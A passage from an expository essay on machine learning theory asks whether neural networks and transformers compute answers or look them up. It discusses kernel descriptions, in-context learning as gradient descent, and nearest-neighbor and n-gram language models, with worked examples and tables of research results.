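Philosophers have had a similar dispute about computation. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* (1990), John Searle claimed that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running the word processor WordStar, because some pattern of molecular movements in it matches the program's formal structure. A big enough wall would be running every program, including any the brain runs. Searle thought a tighter definition could probably block this result. His deeper claim was that nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1, so a computation exists only relative to someone's interpretation.

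Hilary Putnam gave a proof of a related claim in *Representation and Reality* (1988). Chalmers's *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) sets out the proof and replies to it. A finite-state automaton is an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. Suppose one alternates between states A and B, and we watch a rock for seven minutes. The rock's exact physical state never repeats, because it is always receiving slightly different radiation from outside. Let s₁ to s₇ stand for its physical states in the seven minutes. Putnam defines A as "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B as "s₂, s₄ or s₆". The rock then passes through ABABABA, as the automaton requires.

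Chalmers replied that implementing a program takes more than going through the right sequence once. Whenever the rock was in state A, it would have to move to state B, however it had reached A, but a slight change in its surroundings could have sent it somewhere else. An implementation must also be able to make the transitions that don't come up in a given run, and Putnam's mapping covers only what the rock actually did.

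Chalmers conceded that this reply does not exclude every unwanted case. A system with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it implements every automaton that takes no input. He took this as evidence that such automata are too simple to describe a mind. He also found that a device that always outputs 0, if given a dial and a complete record of its inputs, implements an automaton that takes inputs, tests whether each number is prime, and outputs 0 in either case. By the same reasoning, Block's giant lookup table might implement every automaton with the same outward behavior.

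Chalmers's solution was to require states with many separate parts, each corresponding to a different region of the physical system, and rules for how the parts affect each other. A system can still meet this requirement trivially if every part records the states of all the others, but with three parts it would triple in size at each step and be about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times as large after 100 steps. Although such a system could not exist, Chalmers thought it should not count as an implementation, and he left open how to exclude it. He also acknowledged that requiring separate regions might be too strict, since ordinary computers move data around in memory.

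Mark Bishop, in *Counterfactuals cannot count* (2002), rejects Chalmers's appeal to what a system would have done. Chalmers mentions a difficulty that Tim Maudlin raised, which is that it is hard to believe that blocking a currently idle connection changes what the system is experiencing. That difficulty concerns consciousness, but to explain a network's predictions, we do need to know how they would change under other conditions.

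Testing the lookup reading requires changing the stored data, not just the input. The kernel f(x)f(x′) gives the right output for every input, including those nobody ever tries. But if we replace the stored point 1 with the point 2, with coefficient 1/5, the function stays the same. Since the choice of stored example makes no difference, this description is no evidence that anything uses that example to produce the output.

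### What the training run fixes

The path kernel differs from a mapping of Putnam's kind because nobody adjusts it after training to get the right answer. Once the architecture, starting weights, data and training settings are chosen, the training run determines the gradients, and the gradients determine the kernel. The formula can also be tested and could fail, as the older approximation did on Bell and colleagues' digit classifier.

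But the formula describes how a network was trained, which need not correspond to anything the network does when it computes an answer. In the earlier example, the one-weight network trained on (1, 1) and (2, 2) ended at w = 1, and the formula attributed 0.6 of its answer to x = 3 to the first training example and 2.4 to the second. If the network trains on (1, 1) alone, it also ends at w = 1, but the formula attributes the whole answer to (1, 1). The finished networks are identical and do the same multiplication, so the two descriptions differ only because the training data did.

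### Three tests for a redescription

A kernel or memory description of a network can be true, and even checkable, without helping us understand how the network computes its outputs. Such a description helps if it is simpler than the function it describes, if its stored quantities are the same for every input, and if it correctly predicts what happens when the data change.

| Description | Simpler than the function? | Fixed across inputs? | Predicts the effect of changed data? |
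|---|---|---|---|
| K = f(x)f(x′) | No | Yes | No |
| Any kernel, with coefficients chosen for each input | No | No | No |
| Path kernel | No | Not in Domingos's version; yes in Bell and colleagues' version for classifiers | Not without retraining |
| Constant tangent kernel (lazy regime) | Yes, for very wide networks | Yes | Yes, after refitting the coefficients |
| Attention as Hopfield retrieval | It is the same formula | Yes | Yes, for the prompt |
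| Nearest-neighbor search | It is the actual procedure | Yes | Yes, for the stored text |

The path kernel is not a simple description of a network. To compute it, Bell and colleagues needed the network's weights from every training step. For a network with a million weights trained for 10,000 steps, that is ten billion numbers.

It also does not directly show what would happen without a particular example. In the one-weight network trained on (1, 1) and (2, 2), deleting the term for (2, 2) gives a prediction of 0.6 at x = 3, but a network trained without (2, 2) predicts 3, because the whole change in its weight then comes from (1, 1). The kernel here is always xx′, so we can get the right answer by refitting the remaining example's coefficient, without retraining the network. The same method works throughout the lazy regime. But when training changes the kernel, removing an example can change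 the kernel too, and in general we can find the new one only by retraining.

The triviality objection therefore holds only when Domingos's theorem is used as evidence about what a finished network does with an input. It does not apply to the theorem as an account of training, or to the lazy regime, where the kernel is known in advance and the formula gives predictions that could be wrong, such as which patterns a network will learn slowly.

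The Hopfield description of attention does better, within narrow limits. Its update has the same formula as attention, so it is no simpler, but its energy function predicts when a layer will pick out one token and when it will blend several. The effect of changing the stored patterns is also easy to calculate. In the earlier three-pattern example, with β = 1 and the values 10, 20 and 40, the output was 19.2. If we remove the third pattern and rescale the other two weights to add up to 1, the output becomes 14.5, which is exactly what the attention layer would return without that pattern. In a deep network, removing a token also changes the keys that later layers compute for the remaining tokens, so the calculation has to start again from the first layer. The Hopfield description also doesn't predict the effect of removing a document from the training set.

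A nearest-neighbor search literally works by comparing the input with stored examples. Kernel regression on the three stored points predicted 28 at x = 3. Without the point at 4, it predicts 18.2, which we can calculate from the two remaining points alone. A nearest-neighbor language model is a mixed case because it combines such a search with the prediction of an ordinary trained network, which usually also supplies the search's similarity measure. Deleting a stored passage has a predictable effect on the search, but it does not remove whatever the network's weights retain from it.

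## Whether learning from a prompt is comparison or computation

The idea that a model looks up its answers is more plausible for the prompt than for the training set, because the model still has the prompt's examples when it answers. It could compare the new input with those examples, or work out a rule from them and apply it. For simple numerical tasks, a single attention layer can do a calculation that fits both descriptions.

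### Learning linear functions from a prompt

With ordinary text, it is hard to tell whether a model learns a task from the prompt or recognizes one from training. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (Garg, Tsipras and colleagues, 2022) avoids this problem by generating a new task for every prompt. Each task has a hidden list of 20 random weights, w. The prompt contains random inputs, each also a list of 20 numbers, and each input x is followed by its output, the dot product w · x. The prompt ends with a new input, and the model has to predict its output. With one number instead of 20, the prompt might be "1, 2; 2, 4; 3", and the right answer would be 6.

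Garg and colleagues trained a 12-layer transformer on 32 million such prompts and no text. On their scale, a model that always answers 0 has an error of 1. The transformer's error was 0.02 after 20 examples and 0.0006 after 40. Least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function to data, has no error once it has 20 examples, because 20 examples are enough to determine the function's 20 weights.

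The transformer was not retrieving tasks from its training. Picking the best match among all 32 million lists of weights used in that training would have given an error of about 0.2. Another transformer, trained with only 10,000 different lists, did almost as well as the original, although the best match among those lists would give an error of about 0.5.

The transformer was not averaging the nearest examples in the prompt either. In one test, all the example inputs had the same pattern of plus and minus signs, while the new input had a different pattern and so lay far from them. The transformer's error after 40 examples rose only to 0.004, and a nearest-neighbor average did much worse. But the transformer had not learned least squares exactly. When Garg and colleagues tripled the size of the inputs, its error after 40 examples rose to 0.58, while least squares would still have had no error.

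The method also worked for decision trees, which apply up to four yes-or-no tests to an input and then output a number. After 100 examples, a transformer trained on random trees had an error of 0.12, while XGBoost, a standard program for learning trees, had an error of 0.62. XGBoost's error was 0.31 when the inputs were reduced to their plus and minus signs, which are what the tests check.

### One gradient step as an attention sum

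von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed how an attention layer can learn a linear function from a prompt. They used linear attention, which leaves out softmax. It multiplies each value by the plain dot product of the query and the key, then adds up the results.

Suppose the prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and then the query 3. To learn the function f(x) = wx by gradient descent, we can start from w = 0 and take half the squared error, added up over the pairs, as the loss. With a learning rate η, one step changes the weight by

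Δw = η Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ) xᵢ.

If η = 0.2, the change is 0.2 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 2. The new weight is 2, and the answer for x = 3 is 6.

We can get the same answer without ever computing the new weight, by multiplying each term by the query first:

Δw x = η Σ (yᵢ − wxᵢ)(xᵢx).

With w = 0, this is 0.2 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.2 × (6 + 24) = 6. This sum is linear attention, with the example inputs as keys and their outputs as values. The two calculations differ only in the order of multiplication. We can describe the layer as learning a weight and applying it, or as recalling the outputs 2 and 4 and weighting each by the similarity of its input to 3.

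In the layer, each pair is one token (x, y), and the query is the token (3, 0). The key and query matrices keep x and set y to zero. The value matrix sets x to zero and reverses the sign of y. The layer multiplies its sum for each token by 0.2 and adds the result to that token. The query token becomes (3, −6), and reversing the sign of its second entry gives 6.

The layer also updates the pairs to (1, 0) and (2, 0). Their second entries are the errors that remain after the gradient step, and a further layer can use them to take another step. In this example both errors are already zero, but with a learning rate of 0.1 the model needs several layers.

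| Layers | Weight | Remaining errors | Answer for x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 and 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 and 1 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.25 and 0.5 | 5.25 |

At every depth, the answer is still a weighted sum of the query's similarities to the two pairs in the prompt. The coefficients are the same for every query, so the stack of layers is a kernel machine in the strict sense, with those pairs as its stored examples. Von Oswald and colleagues point out that a single layer only weights the given outputs by similarity, as kernel regression does, while a deeper stack keeps correcting its errors.

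With softmax, the layer would return a weighted average of the outputs 2 and 4, which is 3.9 for x = 3 and β = 1. This average can never exceed 4, so this form of comparison cannot continue the pattern. Von Oswald and colleagues found that one softmax head could not match a gradient step. They explain that two heads can approximate one if the layer subtracts one head's output from the other's, because the result no longer has to be an average.

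A feed-forward layer can extend the method to curved functions. It first turns each input x into features m(x). The attention layer can then take a gradient step on a linear function of those features, which makes the kernel m(x) · m(x′). A small transformer that von Oswald and colleagues trained on sine waves behaved almost exactly like this. *How Do Transformers Learn In-Context Beyond Simple Functions?* (2023) gives similar constructions and reports evidence for parts of them in trained transformers. These models compare a new input with the examples in the prompt, using a measure of similarity set by the weights.

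### What small transformers learn

The construction proves only that suitable weights exist. It does not show that training finds them, or that a large language model trained on text has them.

Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single layer of linear attention on prompts with ten examples, and training found almost the same matrices as the constructed ones, apart from a scaling factor. The layer's predictions matched those of one gradient step with the best learning rate, even on inputs larger than those in training, where both methods became less accurate. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) proves that, on linear regression, a single layer of this kind cannot do better than one gradient step.

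Deeper models do better than plain gradient descent run for as many steps as they have layers. Von Oswald and colleagues matched them with a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step. Fu, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* that the models are closer to iterative Newton, a faster method.

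For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the best weight is the sum of xy divided by the sum of x², which is 10/5 = 2. Gradient descent approaches this weight through repeated corrections. Newton's method starts with an estimate m of 1/5 and replaces m with 2m − 5m² in each round to improve it. It then multiplies the result by 10. The table starts from m = 0.1.

| Round | Weight from gradient descent, η = 0.1 | Weight from Newton's method |
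|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 1.875 |
| 4 | 1.875 | 1.992 |
| 5 | 1.938 | 1.99997 |

Each round of gradient descent halves the error, while each round of Newton's method squares it, with the error measured as a fraction of the right answer. Gradient descent would need 16 rounds to get as close as Newton's method does in five.

Fu and colleagues trained a transformer on Garg and colleagues' linear task and extracted a prediction after each layer. The predictions improved at about the rate of Newton's method, with each middle layer matching roughly three iterations. Gradient descent would have needed hundreds of steps to match some individual layers. The transformer also performed well on inputs that vary much more in some directions than in others, which slow gradient descent. However, similar predictions do not prove that two methods are the same, and Fu and colleagues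 acknowledge later work in which a variant of gradient descent mimics Newton's method.

We can write even the answers from Newton's method, and from least squares, which it approaches, as weighted sums of the outputs in the prompt. The weights can be very different from ordinary similarities. Suppose a prompt gives the price of an apple as 3 and the price of an apple and a pear together as 5. Least squares puts the price of a pear at 5 − 3 = 2. This gives the apple example a weight of −1, although an apple alone and a pear alone have no fruit in common. If the prompt contained only the apple's price, its weight would be 0. The weight of an example therefore depends on the other examples, and finding the right weights amounts to solving the problem. If this counts as comparison, then a model can compute an answer by comparison, and the lookup reading can't rely on a contrast between the two.

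### Kernel regression in a language model

A language model might still use a simpler form of comparison. In *Explaining Emergent In-Context Learning as Kernel Regression*, Han, Wang and colleagues (2023) proposed that large models predict a label by averaging the labels in the prompt, giving more weight to examples similar to the query.

One theorem about an ideal predictor assumes that the training text comes from a mixture of simple random processes, one for each task. As the number of examples in a prompt grows, the predictor's answer approaches that of kernel regression on those examples, apart from an error that depends on how far the task differs from the training text as a whole. The kernel compares what two inputs imply about the text that follows them, so two differently worded inputs can count as similar.

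The theorem does not establish how a transformer works, so Han and colleagues examined GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters. In one task, the model labeled movie reviews as positive or negative after seeing labeled examples. Just before the model answered, part of its attention was concentrated on the labels in the prompt. For each of the model's 448 attention heads, the researchers took a vote of these labels, weighted by the head's attention to each one. Across six classification tasks, the vote of the best head for each task matched the model's answer on 63% to 86% of the test items. The vote of a single head used for all six tasks matched on 62% to 82%.

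These figures are weaker evidence than they look. Most of the tasks have two possible labels, so a random vote would agree with the model about half the time. The best of 448 heads is likely to do better than that partly by luck. A head's vote can also agree with the answer without causing it. To test whether the vote caused the answer, the researchers would have had to change that head's attention and see whether the answer changed.

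Han and colleagues also tested whether the heads favor similar examples. They gave the model each review on its own and measured how similar its next-token predictions were across reviews. The heads with the most accurate votes tended to give more attention to examples whose predictions resembled the query's, though the researchers concede that the correlation is "not high".

Kernel regression would explain why examples that resemble the query improve a model's answers. But Han and colleagues mention two known facts it does not explain. The order of the examples affects the answer, whereas a weighted average is the same in any order. Models also often do well even when the labels in the prompt are random. A vote among random labels would give random answers, and a learner that fitted a rule to them would also go wrong.

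A likely explanation is that the model uses the prompt to recognize a familiar kind of task and then relies on what it learned in training. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes a related theory in which the model averages over all hypotheses consistent with the prompt. In both cases, much of the answer comes from the weights, so evidence about the prompt cannot establish whether the model looked the answer up.

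### Prompting compared with fine-tuning

In 2023, Damai Dai and colleagues went further and proposed that a language model reading examples in effect fine-tunes itself on them. Gradient descent would then change the transformer's own weights, rather than a small linear function represented inside it, as in von Oswald and colleagues' construction.

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, tested this on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model. They prompted the model with up to eight examples, fine-tuned a copy on the same examples, and compared the most likely next tokens. The top ten tokens from the prompted and fine-tuned models overlapped less than those from two prompts with the same examples in different orders. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave accuracies of only 36% to 49% on four tasks. Fine-tuning on 512 examples raised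 them to between 65% and 75%, comparable to the accuracies of prompts with far fewer examples.

Shen and colleagues also note that LLaMA's answers depend on the order of the examples in the prompt, whereas gradient descent on all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, reply that gradient descent also becomes sensitive to order if it uses one example at a time. That removes the contradiction in principle, but Shen and colleagues found that LLaMA's answers varied more with the order of examples in the prompt than with their order during fine-tuning with SGD or Adam.

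Another of their objections is less convincing. In a model of LLaMA's size, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would make more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices zero, and LLaMA's matrices have far fewer zeros. But von Oswald and colleagues note that other constructions also work, because the layer's output depends only on certain products of its matrices. Matrices with few zeros can give the same products, and the products themselves can have few zeros if the model represents its tokens in different coordinates.

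Deutch and colleagues reexamined the evidence for Dai and colleagues' proposal, some of it from a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Putting examples in a prompt changes the outputs of a model's attention layers, and so does fine-tuning on those examples. The evidence consisted of scores for how similar these two changes are, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Dai and colleagues rescaled the outputs before subtracting them to calculate each change, and Deutch and colleagues showed that this can give two unrelated random changes a score of 0.25.

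They corrected the method and added an untrained model with random weights as a control. This model could not learn from a prompt. The table shows averages over five tasks.

| Change compared | Trained model | Untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the attention layers | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Attention scores before softmax | 0.22 | 0.15 |

For the outputs, the trained model was no more similar to its fine-tuned version than the untrained model was, so this score is no evidence that prompting works like fine-tuning. For the attention scores, the trained model was more similar than the untrained model on three of the five tasks.

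Deutch and colleagues also pointed out that when a model reads a prompt, each layer can use only the results of the layers below it, whereas in fine-tuning, the change to a layer also depends on the layers above. They designed a form of gradient descent that removes this difference by having each layer learn from its own prediction of the next token. Across six tasks, it raised the average score from 0.10 to 0.17 for the outputs and from 0.27 to 0.34 for the attention scores. The scores were still low, and the researchers could not rule out that the new method did better only because it made larger changes to the weights.

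These results count against the idea that language models fine-tune themselves on their prompts. They don't exclude von Oswald and colleagues' more modest idea that a model fits a small function to the prompt, because it could do that without imitating a change to its own weights. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a single matrix in one layer and still found a clear gap, but they could not test every part of the model that might contain such a function. Both studies used models much smaller than the leading ones of 2026.

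### Prompts as implicit weight changes

More recent work shows that we can always describe the effect of a prompt as a change in weights. *Learning without training* (2025) considers an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer whose first weight matrix is W. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query alone, and a′ its output when the prompt also contains examples. The feed-forward layer then computes Wa′. It would get the same result from a, without the examples, if its matrix were

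W′ = W + W(a′ − a)aᵀ / (a · a),

because multiplying this by a gives Wa + W(a′ − a) = Wa′. For instance, if W, a and a′ are the single numbers 4, 2 and 3, the layer computes 4 × 3 = 12, and a weight of 6 would give the same result from 2. The change to W is a single outer product, like one stored fact in the memories that Nichani and colleagues studied.

The model never makes this change, so *Learning without training* calls it implicit. As the model reads more of the prompt, these changes form a series, which the paper describes as a form of gradient descent. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) proves a similar result for the layers of Google's Gemma models, as long as certain intermediate values are not zero. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the formula further and leaves models trained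 on language to future work.

The triviality objection applies to the formula for W′. As long as a is not zero, the formula holds for any weights, including random ones, and for any text in the prompt, including text with no examples. An implicit weight change is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything from the prompt, by comparison or otherwise.

The change also depends on the query. If another query with the same examples gave a = 1 and a′ = 3, the equivalent weight would be 12 instead of 6. Fine-tuning and the gradient step in von Oswald and colleagues' construction each produce one set of weights for all queries. In that construction, the weight 2 gives the right answer for every x.

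## How far explicit nearest-neighbor lookup predicts text

A nearest-neighbor language model looks up stored text, so its results are direct evidence of what lookup can contribute. The best-known version is the kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbor language model), which Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues introduced in *Generalization through Memorization* (2019).

### Searching for similar contexts

The kNN-LM uses an ordinary trained transformer to build a store of key-value pairs. The transformer reads a collection of text once, with its weights unchanged, and the program saves one pair at each position. The key is a list of 1,024 numbers from the transformer's last layer that represents the preceding text, and the value is the token that came next. A text of 103 million tokens produces 103 million pairs.

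To predict the next token of a new text, the transformer turns that text into a list of the same kind, and the program finds the 1,024 neighbors whose keys are closest to it. Each neighbor gets the weight exp(−d), where d is the squared distance between its key and the new list. The probability p_kNN of a token is the share of the total weight held by neighbors whose value is that token. This is kernel regression with a Gaussian kernel, limited to the nearest stored points.

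Suppose the new text is "The Norwegian parliament meets in" and the search returns only three neighbors.

| Stored context | Next token | d | Weight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Norway's lawmakers gathered in" | Oslo | 1.0 | 0.368 | 44% |
| "The Norwegian festival takes place in" | Bergen | 1.1 | 0.333 | 40% |
| "Parliament opened yesterday in" | Oslo | 2.0 | 0.135 | 16% |

Here p_kNN is 0.6 for "Oslo", 0.4 for "Bergen" and 0 for every other token. The kNN-LM then mixes these values with the transformer's own prediction, p_LM:

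p = λ p_kNN + (1 − λ) p_LM.

Khandelwal and colleagues chose λ by trying several values on text outside the training set, and 0.25 worked best for Wikipedia. If the transformer gives "Oslo" a probability of 0.1, the mixture gives it 0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.225. A token that follows none of the neighbors loses a quarter of the probability the transformer gave it.

### Gains in perplexity

Perplexity is the usual measure of how well a language model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that always gives the actual next token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20. The table shows how adding a store changed the perplexity of a transformer with 247 million weights.

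| Training text | Stored text | Test text | Without store | With store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, 103 million tokens | The same | Wikipedia | 18.65 | 16.12 |
| Books, 700 million tokens | The same | Books | 11.89 | 10.89 |
| Wikipedia, 100 million tokens | Wikipedia, 2.9 billion tokens | Wikipedia | 19.59 | 13.73 |
| Wikipedia, 2.9 billion tokens | Books | Books | 34.84 | 20.47 |

In the first two rows, the transformer had already trained on all the stored text, and searching that text still helped. In the third row, searching 2.9 billion tokens gave a lower perplexity than the 15.17 reached by training on them. A transformer of this size can retain only a small part of so much text, so a larger one might have narrowed the difference. In the last row, searching the store closed about three fifths of the gap between a transformer trained on Wikipedia and one trained on books.

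These gains depend on what the transformer had already learned, because its representations determine which contexts count as close. Khandelwal and colleagues give the example of "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote", which any English speaker would expect to continue the same way. To test whether simple matching would work as well, they replaced the search with an n-gram model, which counts what followed the last few words in the training text. The n-gram model lowered perplexity by only 0.2, compared with 1.9 for the search on the same test.

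The search helped most with rare patterns, such as names, facts and sentences that nearly repeat a training sentence. One test passage, about a New Zealand rugby team, ended with "Having made a significant impact on the". Several stored contexts ended with "impact on the", but the search gave almost all the weight to one about the team's captain. The search gave the correct next word, "development", a probability of 0.998, compared with 0.124 from the transformer alone.

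Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether a transformer that had memorized the training text could replace the store. They trained one until it predicted every training token perfectly, but its perplexity on new text was 28.59, much worse than the original model's 17.96. Mixing its predictions with the original's lowered the original's perplexity by only 0.1. The new model had memorized the text in the store, but its representations no longer generalized well. Stored examples help a model only if it also has a good measure of similarity, as results with the recursive feature machine showed for modular arithmetic.

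### Why searching familiar text helps

It is puzzling that a model benefits from looking up text it has already trained on. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, point out that the last step of an ordinary language model is already a comparison. The model takes the dot product of its representation of the context with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the results into probabilities. Nearest-neighbor lookup makes much the same comparison, but with an average of about 5,000 stored vectors per token, one for each time the token occurred.

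The search also differs in using representations from slightly earlier in the last layer, before the final feed-forward step. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by replacing the store with a small learned table that takes its input from the same point and has one vector per token. The store lowered their transformer's perplexity from 21.75 to 19.10, and the table lowered it to 20.35. By their estimate, 55% of the improvement came from using a second representation of the context and required no stored examples.

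Giving the table more vectors per token did not produce the rest of the improvement. The real store, however, helped more as it grew, and even 5% of it was better than none. So this part of the improvement does seem to come from the examples.

The kNN-LM's performance also depends partly on how it searches for neighbors and weights them. Exact search over 150 million keys is slow, so the model uses an approximate method, which gave a lower perplexity (19.2) than exact search (19.7). Xu and colleagues suggest that the small errors in approximate search keep the model from relying too heavily on individual training examples. The temperature, which controls how evenly the weight is spread over the neighbors, changed perplexity by up to 3.7% in some settings.

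### Writing longer texts

*kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which better predictions of human text did not lead to better writing. Adding a nearest-neighbor store lowered a small GPT-2 model's perplexity on Wikipedia from 14.8 to 12.6. Given the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 passages, the model generated the next 150, with and without the search.

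MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text overall, rose from 0.773 to 0.793 with nearest-neighbor search. But with another method of choosing tokens from the model's probabilities, it fell from 0.807 to 0.793. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations and preferred the ones written without the search 51% of the time. All three agreed on only 17 of the 45 pairs, so the comparison could not have detected a small difference.

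Wang and colleagues found that the search raised the probability of the actual next token in only 42% of cases and lowered it in the other 58%. Perplexity can still improve if the gains are large enough. Suppose the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.225, as in the "Oslo" example, for four tokens out of ten and falls by a quarter for the other six. Perplexity then falls by 14%. When a model writes a long text, the more frequent small decreases in probability can cancel out the benefit of the large increases.

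A kNN-LM would do much better if it used the search only when it helps. Xu and colleagues calculated that choosing the better of the two predictions for each token would lower their model's perplexity to about 14, but that choice requires knowing the correct token in advance.

The uncertainty of the search's predictions also rose faster than the transformer's as the generated text grew longer. Wang and colleagues suspect that text written by the model becomes less like anything in the store, which makes close matches harder to find.

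### Questions that combine several facts

In *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024) tested the kNN-LM on 22 datasets with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. They built one store from 610 million tokens of Wikipedia, news and reviews, and another from 200 million tokens of mathematics textbooks. A store on the same subject as the test text lowered perplexity, but one on a different subject raised it. For Llama-2 on Wikipedia, perplexity fell from 10.6 to 9.7 with the first store and rose to 11.3 with the mathematics store.

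The table shows some of Llama-2's scores, out of 100.

| Task | No store | General store | Mathematics store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether customer reviews are positive | 74.6 | 77.0 | 73.7 |
| Judging whether film reviews are positive | 79.7 | 79.5 | 82.6 |
| Natural Questions (factual questions) | 23.2 | 22.5 | 21.1 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine facts) | 22.7 | 22.5 | 21.3 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 41.8 | 38.3 | 41.0 |
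| GSM8K (arithmetic word problems) | 14.8 | 12.1 | 13.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (varied reasoning puzzles) | 30.7 | 32.1 | 30.8 |

Geng and colleagues conclude that the search helps with tasks that need only pattern matching and hurts reasoning. The evidence that it doesn't help reasoning is stronger than the evidence that it hurts, because most of the other two models' reasoning scores changed by less than one point. The gains on simple tasks don't always come from retrieving relevant passages. Searching the textbooks improved Llama-2's judgments of film reviews, but in one case the researchers examined, the retrieved passages had nothing to do with the review.

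The individual failures below show more clearly what the search does wrong. In each, the model answered correctly without the search and incorrectly with it.

- One question asked which actor starred in *Stargate SG-1* and also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*. The search found passages about other *Stargate* actors, and the answer changed from Don S. Davis to Michael Shanks. No single stored passage combined the two facts.
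- Another question asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, which is Tesco. The search found a passage in which "Supermarket giant" came before "Asda", and the answer became Asda.
- A counting problem listed three violins, three trombones, a flute and four trumpets. The search found contexts that also called for a number, such as "with a total completion time of", and the answer changed from 11 to 10.

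In all three, the stored contexts called for the same kind of next word as the question. A search for likely next words can show that a number belongs in the gap, but finding the right number requires counting the instruments in this question.

Geng and colleagues also tested whether a better search would solve the problem. They put the test questions and their answers into the store, so the right answer was always among the neighbors. Llama-3's score rose from 55.8 to 95.6 on OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, but only from 23.6 to 46.4 on Natural Questions and from 25.1 to 49.9 on HotpotQA. They take this as a sign that perfect retrieval would not be enough for reasoning.

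However, the mixing formula might account for part of the remaining failure. In their main experiments, λ was at most 0.3. Suppose λ is 0.3, the search gives the right answer a probability of 1, and the model gives that answer 0.1 and a wrong one 0.6. The mixture then gives the right answer 0.37 and the wrong one 0.42, so its top answer is still wrong. But raising λ would not help with an ordinary store. When Geng and colleagues tuned λ on examples from HotpotQA and OpenBookQA, the best value was close to 0, which effectively turns the search off.

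In these results, the search supplies only next tokens. Many other systems retrieve whole passages and put them in the prompt, where the network can combine them with the question before answering.

### Exact matches in hundreds of billions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) tested lookup without a learned measure of similarity. The program finds the longest stretch at the end of a text that also occurs in its stored collection, then counts which tokens follow it there. If that stretch is "born in the town of", and "Bergen" follows it in three of its four occurrences in the collection, the program gives "Bergen" a probability of 75%.

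The main test used a collection of 360 billion tokens. The researchers first removed documents that overlapped heavily with the test text, since the program could otherwise have copied the answers. They counted a prediction as correct if the program gave the actual next token more than half the probability. The program was correct for 47% of tokens, while a version that used only the last four tokens was correct for 29%. When at least 15 preceding tokens matched text in the collection, the program's accuracy was over 75%.

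But half the time, the match was no longer than six tokens. Even a collection of this size rarely matches a new text for more than a few words, as we would expect from the enormous number of possible sequences in Block's example. The program was good at completing long words, common phrases and names that had already begun, such as "Trinity College" after "Tr". It was poor at producing the first token of a name, which usually requires knowing a fact.

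Exact matching nevertheless finds things that a large network misses. When Liu and colleagues mixed exact-match predictions from a collection of 1.8 trillion tokens with those of the largest Llama-2 model, which has 70 billion weights, perplexity fell from 4.65 to 3.95. As with the kNN-LM, the improvement did not carry over to generating text. In early trials, exact matching sometimes predicted completely irrelevant tokens that led the model off topic, and Liu and colleagues warn that the mixture may make generated text worse.

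### Counting rules that match a transformer

Infini-gram's accuracy shows how well counting predicts human text, but not whether transformers predict by counting. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) compared transformers' predictions directly with those of 378 counting rules. Each rule looks at up to seven of the most recent tokens and, for each one, either requires it, ignores it or accepts any token in its place. The rule then counts what followed matching contexts in the training data. For "the tired dog", one rule counts what came after that exact phrase, and another counts what came after "the", then any token, then "dog".

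Nguyen trained a transformer with 160 million weights on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote. For every token in 100 new stories, he then found the rule whose probabilities were closest to the transformer's. The table shows how often the rule and the transformer had the same top prediction.

| Rules to choose from | Same top prediction |
|---|---|
| Longest match only, fixed in advance | 56.7% |
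| Last one to seven tokens, all required | 65.6% |
| As above, but rules may ignore tokens | 71.1% |
| All 378 rules | 78.0% |

Only the first figure measures how well a rule fixed in advance predicts the transformer's output. For the others, Nguyen chose the rule for each token after seeing what the transformer predicted, so part of the improvement comes from having more rules to choose from. For this reason, Nguyen calls the rules "descriptions, not explanations". They have some of the same weakness as coefficients chosen separately for each input, but they can't fit everything. The chosen rule's top prediction still differed from the transformer's for 22% of tokens, and for 32% with a larger model trained on Wikipedia.

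The transformer's predictions agreed most closely with the rules in contexts where transformers from separate training runs made similar predictions, including contexts that are common in the training data. Early in training, its predictions moved closer to rules based on a few tokens. Later, they moved away from those rules but kept approaching rules that use more of the context.

Nguyen doesn't expect such rules to explain everything advanced models do. Writing a thirty-line rhyming poem about mathematics, for example, requires more than associations between particular tokens.

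Transformers are also not especially good at learning tables of counts. *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) reports that they do worse than simple counting when each short context has its own arbitrary probabilities for the next symbol. The probabilities for different contexts are then unrelated, so a model can only learn them as a table.

### Networks that imitate the search

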